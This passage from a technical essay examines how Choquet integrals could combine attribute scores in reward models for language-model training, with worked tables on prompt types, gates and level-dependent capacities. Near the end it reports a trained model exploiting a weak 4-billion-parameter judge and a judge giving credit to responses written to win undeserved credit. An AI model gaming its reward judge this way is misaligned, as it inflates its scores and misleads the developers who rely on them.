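A tree of Choquet integrals with 16 inputs each can keep all 65,536 features, but it needs four levels, 4,369 integrals and about 590,000 free parameters, and each feature interacts directly with only 15 others. It helps to group correlated features. In the duplicate example, the shares of c₁ and c₂ were arbitrary but their sum was not, so a group containing both has a well-defined importance. Kazmierczak and colleagues rely on correlated scores, which their nodes merge, and they advise checking for such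 correlations before applying the method elsewhere.

Another option is to learn sparse masses from preference data, as Herin, Perny and Sokolovska do in *Learning Preference Models with Sparse Interactions of Criteria*. The slides for *Learning Preference Models*, a talk on this approach, note that limiting set size excludes some very simple models. For example, the minimum over all attributes needs just one mass, on the full set. In numerical tests, Herin and colleagues found that learning sparse masses had advantages over limiting set size in advance.

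With learned features, though, fitting the model still means choosing among 2.1 billion candidate pairs, most of which have almost no data. A developer could consider only pairs whose features are active together in at least 100 answers. That would leave at most 29 million pairs, but the choice between two near-identical features would still be arbitrary.

A low-rank model gives each feature a short list of numbers and calculates a pair's mass by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. With eight numbers per feature and one mass for the feature alone, the model again needs about 590,000 parameters. It can also estimate an interaction between features that were never active together, based on how each interacts with others, though this is a guess that depends on the low-rank assumption.

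Low rank does not ensure monotonicity. Suppose each attribute has just one number: 0.6 for correctness, 0.5 for safety and −0.4 for clarity. Clarity then has a pair mass of −0.24 with correctness and −0.20 with safety. If clarity's own mass is 0.20 and clarity is the lowest score, the reward changes with clarity at a rate of 0.20 − 0.24 − 0.20 = −0.24, so writing more clearly lowers the reward. An exact check compares each feature's own mass with the sum of its negative pair masses, which involves all 2.1 billion pairs. Requiring all the numbers to be non-negative guarantees monotonicity without this check, but it rules out substitutes.

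### The sizes tested so far

Racine (2023) notes that most applications of the Choquet integral have had relatively few inputs. In the experiments by Fallah Tehrani and colleagues, general capacities worked on datasets with 4 to 8 attributes, although they often needed a limit on set size when data were scarce. *Improving Network Anomaly Detection via Choquet-Integral-Based Feature Aggregation* (2026) reduced 79 data columns to at most 10 before applying a generalised Choquet integral, and the largest gain came with four.

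CHOQOLATE extends the tested range of 2-additive integrals to 15–226 concepts, but only for classifying images and with a penalty on interactions. ArmoRM's 19 attributes or 32 selected features would fall within that range. SARM's 65,536 features are 290 times the largest number tested.

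## One capacity for all prompts and all score levels

The running example assumes that the same capacity applies to every prompt and to both low and high scores. Either assumption can be wrong. Possible fixes are to use several tables of importances and interactions instead of one, or to use no table at all.

### A medical question and a poem

Suppose one user asks how much of a painkiller a child can take, and another asks for a sonnet about a storm. In the medical answer, correctness is worth little without safety. In the poem, correctness means keeping to the requested form and subject, and a reader may value that as much in a disturbing poem as in a gentle one. Two small capacities represent these preferences, and the third row is their mean.

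| | Correct | Safe | Both | Interaction | Importance of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | +0.6 | 0.50 |
| Poem | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | +0.3 | 0.55 |

The integral is linear in the capacity, as Timonin notes, so the mean capacity gives every answer the mean of its two totals.

| Answer (correct, safe) | Medical question | Poem | Mean |
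|---|---|---|---|
| P (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Q (0.9, 0.3) | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| R (0.9, 0.1) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

P ranks first under the medical capacity and last under the poem capacity. Under the mean capacity it ranks in the middle, which is wrong for both prompts. The mean interaction between correctness and safety, +0.3, doesn't match either prompt. If the two were substitutes in the poem, with an interaction of −0.6, the mean interaction would be zero.

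A fit to pooled comparisons would shift from the mean towards whichever kind of prompt supplied more comparisons, so the published interaction would partly measure the mix of prompts. People prefer P to Q for one prompt and Q to P for the other, and no function of the scores alone, whatever its formula, can reproduce both preferences.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) goes further and assumes that the relevant attributes and their weights depend on the two answers as well as the prompt. A Choquet integral can capture some of this dependence, because the weight it gives each attribute depends on the order of the answer's attribute scores. But if the weights can change with each pair of answers, people may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward model that gives each answer a single score can represent such a cycle.

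### A capacity for each type of prompt

The simplest repair is to sort prompts into types and fit a separate capacity to each. With five attributes and interactions limited to pairs, a capacity has 14 free parameters, so ten types need 140. *RUBAS* does something similar with weighted sums, using separate weights for benign, sensitive and harmful prompts. Its training set has 2,000 harmful prompts, 235 sensitive and 118 benign, so a capacity fitted only to the benign prompts would have little data.

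The type of prompt can even change whether an attribute is desirable. One of the baselines in *RUBAS* is a rule that requires the AI agent to call a tool when the prompt is benign or sensitive, and to refuse without calling one when the prompt is harmful. A single capacity cannot reward calling a tool in one case and avoiding it in the other, but separate capacities can if the developer reverses the scale of the tool-calling attribute for harmful prompts.

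Choosing weights separately for each prompt does not always help. *RUBAS* compared fixed weights with weights that a language model chose for each prompt. Across three models, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and utility scores between 1.0 point lower and 0.8 points higher. However, a language model still wrote the criteria separately for each prompt, which may have made adaptable weights unnecessary. The experiment also did not test interactions, since both versions used weighted sums.

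With a few prompt types, a reader can compare one short table per type. A developer should first check that separate capacities predict preferences on new prompts better than a shared one does. Some prompts belong to two types, such as a request for a poem about medicine doses. A weighted mean of capacities is itself a capacity, so the developer can mix the capacities for the two types. A mix of 70% medical and 30% poem would have an interaction of 0.42.

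### A network that outputs a capacity

Instead of using types, a developer could train a network to output a capacity from the prompt, much as ArmoRM's second network outputs weights. No published reward model seems to do this. Kazmierczak and colleagues train a separate integral for each class of image, but each integral stays the same for every image.

With the form that uses minima and maxima, such a network needs only a softmax over n² outputs for n attributes, which is 25 for five attributes and 361 for ArmoRM's 19. Every prompt then gets a valid capacity, so its reward is monotone in the attribute scores.

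This guarantee holds only if the network does not take the answer as input. Suppose it does, and it gives answer Q the poem capacity, for a total of 0.66. If raising Q's correctness from 0.9 to 1.0 makes the network switch to the medical capacity, the total falls to 0.44.

The model then has a different table for every prompt. A developer can publish the average and spread of each index over a collection of prompts. With equal numbers of the two prompts above, the interaction would average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3. But these figures do not show why the network assigns a particular capacity to a prompt. A developer also cannot determine that capacity directly from the data, because a single prompt usually comes with far fewer comparisons than a capacity has parameters. GEAR's graphs in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* also differ from prompt to prompt, but a person can read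 each one.

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) scores every answer on the same five attributes and takes the plain average, so each score contributes a fifth of its value to the reward. Averaging makes the reward easy to interpret, but it can't represent interactions between attributes or adjust their weights to suit the prompt.

### Why a capacity cannot produce a cliff

The gate in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, published in May 2026, sets the reward to zero when the score on an essential attribute falls below 0.5. With the original weights of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, and safety as the only essential attribute, a perfectly correct and clear answer gets a reward of 0.775 if its safety score is 0.50, but zero if its safety score is 0.49.

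No capacity on these three scores can reproduce the gate, because when one score rises, a Choquet total rises by no more than that score does. Raising safety from 0.49 to 0.50 adds at most 0.01 to the total, whereas the gate adds 0.775.

The obstacle is that the rate at which the integral changes with each score can shift only where two scores cross. The gate does satisfy monotonicity, since it never lowers the reward when a score rises. *Enabling Explainable Fusion in Deep Learning with Fuzzy Integral Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network in which a selector picks a linear sum based only on the order of the inputs. If a safety score passes 0.5 without overtaking another score, the network keeps using the same sum.

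A developer can still get a cliff by adding an attribute. Let v be 1 if safety is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With c, s and l for the three scores,

total = 0.40 · min(v, c) + 0.45 · min(v, s) + 0.15 · min(v, l).

Every minimum is 0 when v is 0, and the weighted sum remains when v is 1, so this 2-additive Choquet integral of four attributes equals the gated reward exactly. The sudden drop in reward now comes from the scorer that produces v. *CARE* (2026) uses a gated reward of this kind, multiplying the rubric score by yes-or-no verdicts on constraints against reward hacking, so that one violation gives zero.

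The table of importances is still short but is now harder to interpret. It gives v an importance of 0.5 and safety 0.225, although both measure safety, and it does not show where the threshold is. A developer who wants the score to change steeply instead of jumping at the threshold can let v rise gradually from 0 to 1 as safety goes from 0.45 to 0.55.

Before applying the gate, the method rescales each criterion's scores within a group of answers to the same prompt. If all the answers do well but not equally well, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. The gate also gives zero to an answer with partial scores on two essential criteria, so an answer that scores 0.90 on both can get zero because the other answers scored 0.99. No function of an answer's own scores, including a Choquet integral, can reproduce this.

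The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that reads images and text, on three datasets. They compared their method with training that checks only the final answer, and averaged the results over 15 benchmarks. The model scored 73.5 before training.

| Training data | Final answer only | Robust rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

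For both methods, they reported the checkpoint with the highest average on these same benchmarks, so all the trained scores are somewhat inflated. The comparison also cannot show whether the gate helped, because the two methods also differ in their rubrics and rescaling. Testing the gate would require comparing it with an ungated weighted sum that uses the same rubrics.

A gate also increases the effect of scoring errors. The trained judge scored 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses. On responses written to win undeserved credit, it had a false-positive rate of 18.0%. In a weighted sum, one wrong verdict changes the reward by that criterion's weight, but with a gate, a wrong verdict on an essential criterion can add or remove the whole reward.

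### Capacities that depend on the level

*The choquet integral with respect to a level dependent capacity* (Greco, Matarazzo and Giove, 2011) replaces the ordinary integral's single capacity with a separate capacity μₜ for each score threshold t. The weight of a layer then depends on its level as well as on which attributes reach it.

Infinitely many capacities would be impossible to learn, so the usual version divides the scale into intervals and uses one capacity for each. The total is a sum of ordinary Choquet integrals, one per interval. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2019), in *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding*, illustrate the need for separate capacities with a school dean who ranks six students by their marks out of 30. The table lists the students from best to worst, with totals calculated from one pair of capacities that fits the dean's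 ranking.

| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 28 | 28.0 |
| C | 26 | 30 | 27.6 |
| B | 30 | 26 | 26.8 |
| E | 25 | 21 | 24.2 |
| F | 21 | 25 | 23.4 |
| D | 23 | 23 | 23.0 |

The dean wants strong students to be good at both subjects, but sees one relatively good mark as a promising start for a weak student. No single capacity can represent both preferences. Preferring A to C requires 28 > 26 + 4 · μ(physics), so μ(physics) must be less than 0.5. Preferring F to D requires 21 + 4 · μ(physics) > 23, so μ(physics) must be greater than 0.5.

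The totals in the table use weights of 0.8 for mathematics and 0.6 for physics up to a mark of 25, and 0.2 and 0.4 above it. The subjects are therefore substitutes up to 25 (interaction −0.4) and complements above it (interaction +0.4).

In a reward model, a level-dependent capacity could represent someone who stops caring about safety once the safety score passes 0.8. Above that level, adding safety to a set of attributes would leave the set's weight unchanged. An ordinary capacity on the same scores cannot represent this preference.

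A level-dependent Choquet integral still cannot produce a cliff, because every weight lies between 0 and 1 at every level. It also cannot withhold credit for correctness only from unsafe answers. At level 0.7, an answer whose correctness score alone reaches that level gets the weight μ₀.₇(c), whether its safety score is 0.3 or 0.6.

Greco and colleagues extend the importance and interaction indices to this setting, so a developer can publish one table for each interval. Averaging the tables would again hide how the interaction changes with score level. Over the whole scale from 0 to 30, the average interaction between the dean's two subjects is −0.27, even though the subjects are complementary for strong students.

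Fitting the extra capacities also requires more data. Arcidiacono and colleagues add a student with 26 in mathematics and 29 in physics, and another with 30 and 27. The dean's ranking of six students does not determine which of the two is better. When they treat all the weights that fit the ranking as equally likely, the second student ranks higher with probability 8/9.

Another risk is choosing the intervals to fit the data. Arcidiacono and colleagues advise agreeing on them with the decision maker, so that the break points mean something to that person. A developer with thousands of anonymous annotators cannot do this, and would have to fix the break points in advance or test them on new comparisons. Arcidiacono and colleagues also offer a version in which the set weights change gradually between reference levels. The total is still linear in the unknown weights, so a Bradley-Terry fit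 with fixed utilities would remain convex.

### Training without a total

Developers can also avoid combining the attributes. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, March 2026) sorts the criteria of HealthBench into five groups: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. In each stage of training, the reward comes from only one group, and the next stage uses another. Within a group, the reward is still a weighted sum.

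Lan trained four sizes of the Qwen3 model on 4,000 prompts and tested them on another 1,000, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Model | Weighted sum of all criteria | Alternating groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

The gains were small but consistent, and each training step took roughly half as long because the judge had fewer criteria to check. Alternation did not prevent the model from exploiting a weak judge. The 4-billion-parameter judge that supplied the rewards scored the trained model at 0.84, while a 32-billion-parameter judge scored it at 0.66.

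Lan's explanation is that averaging the groups makes the rewards of different answers more alike. The variance among answers to the same prompt was 0.10 for the weighted sum and 0.16 to 0.20 for the single groups. The lower variance is probably not the whole explanation, because the training algorithm divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which cancels any difference that is only in spread.

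Without a total, there is no table of importances and interactions to publish. The trade-offs still exist but depend on the training schedule. With Qwen3-4B, five random orders of the groups scored an average of 0.712. A search that tried every group on 30% of the data before each stage raised the score to 0.746. The search used every group three times in 15 stages, so only the order had changed. The method also cannot rank two finished answers when one is more accurate and the other more complete.

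Lan's five fixed groups could also be useful for a Choquet integral, because they would give the capacity the same attributes for every prompt. Individual rubric criteria vary in number and meaning, so an interaction between "criterion 1" and "criterion 2" has no consistent meaning across prompts. But only 1,491 of HealthBench's 5,000 prompts have any criterion in the accuracy group, so the developer would have to decide how to treat a missing score. In the running example, setting a missing correctness score to 0 for every answer makes safety count 1.5 times as much as clarity, while setting it to 1 makes safety count six times as much.
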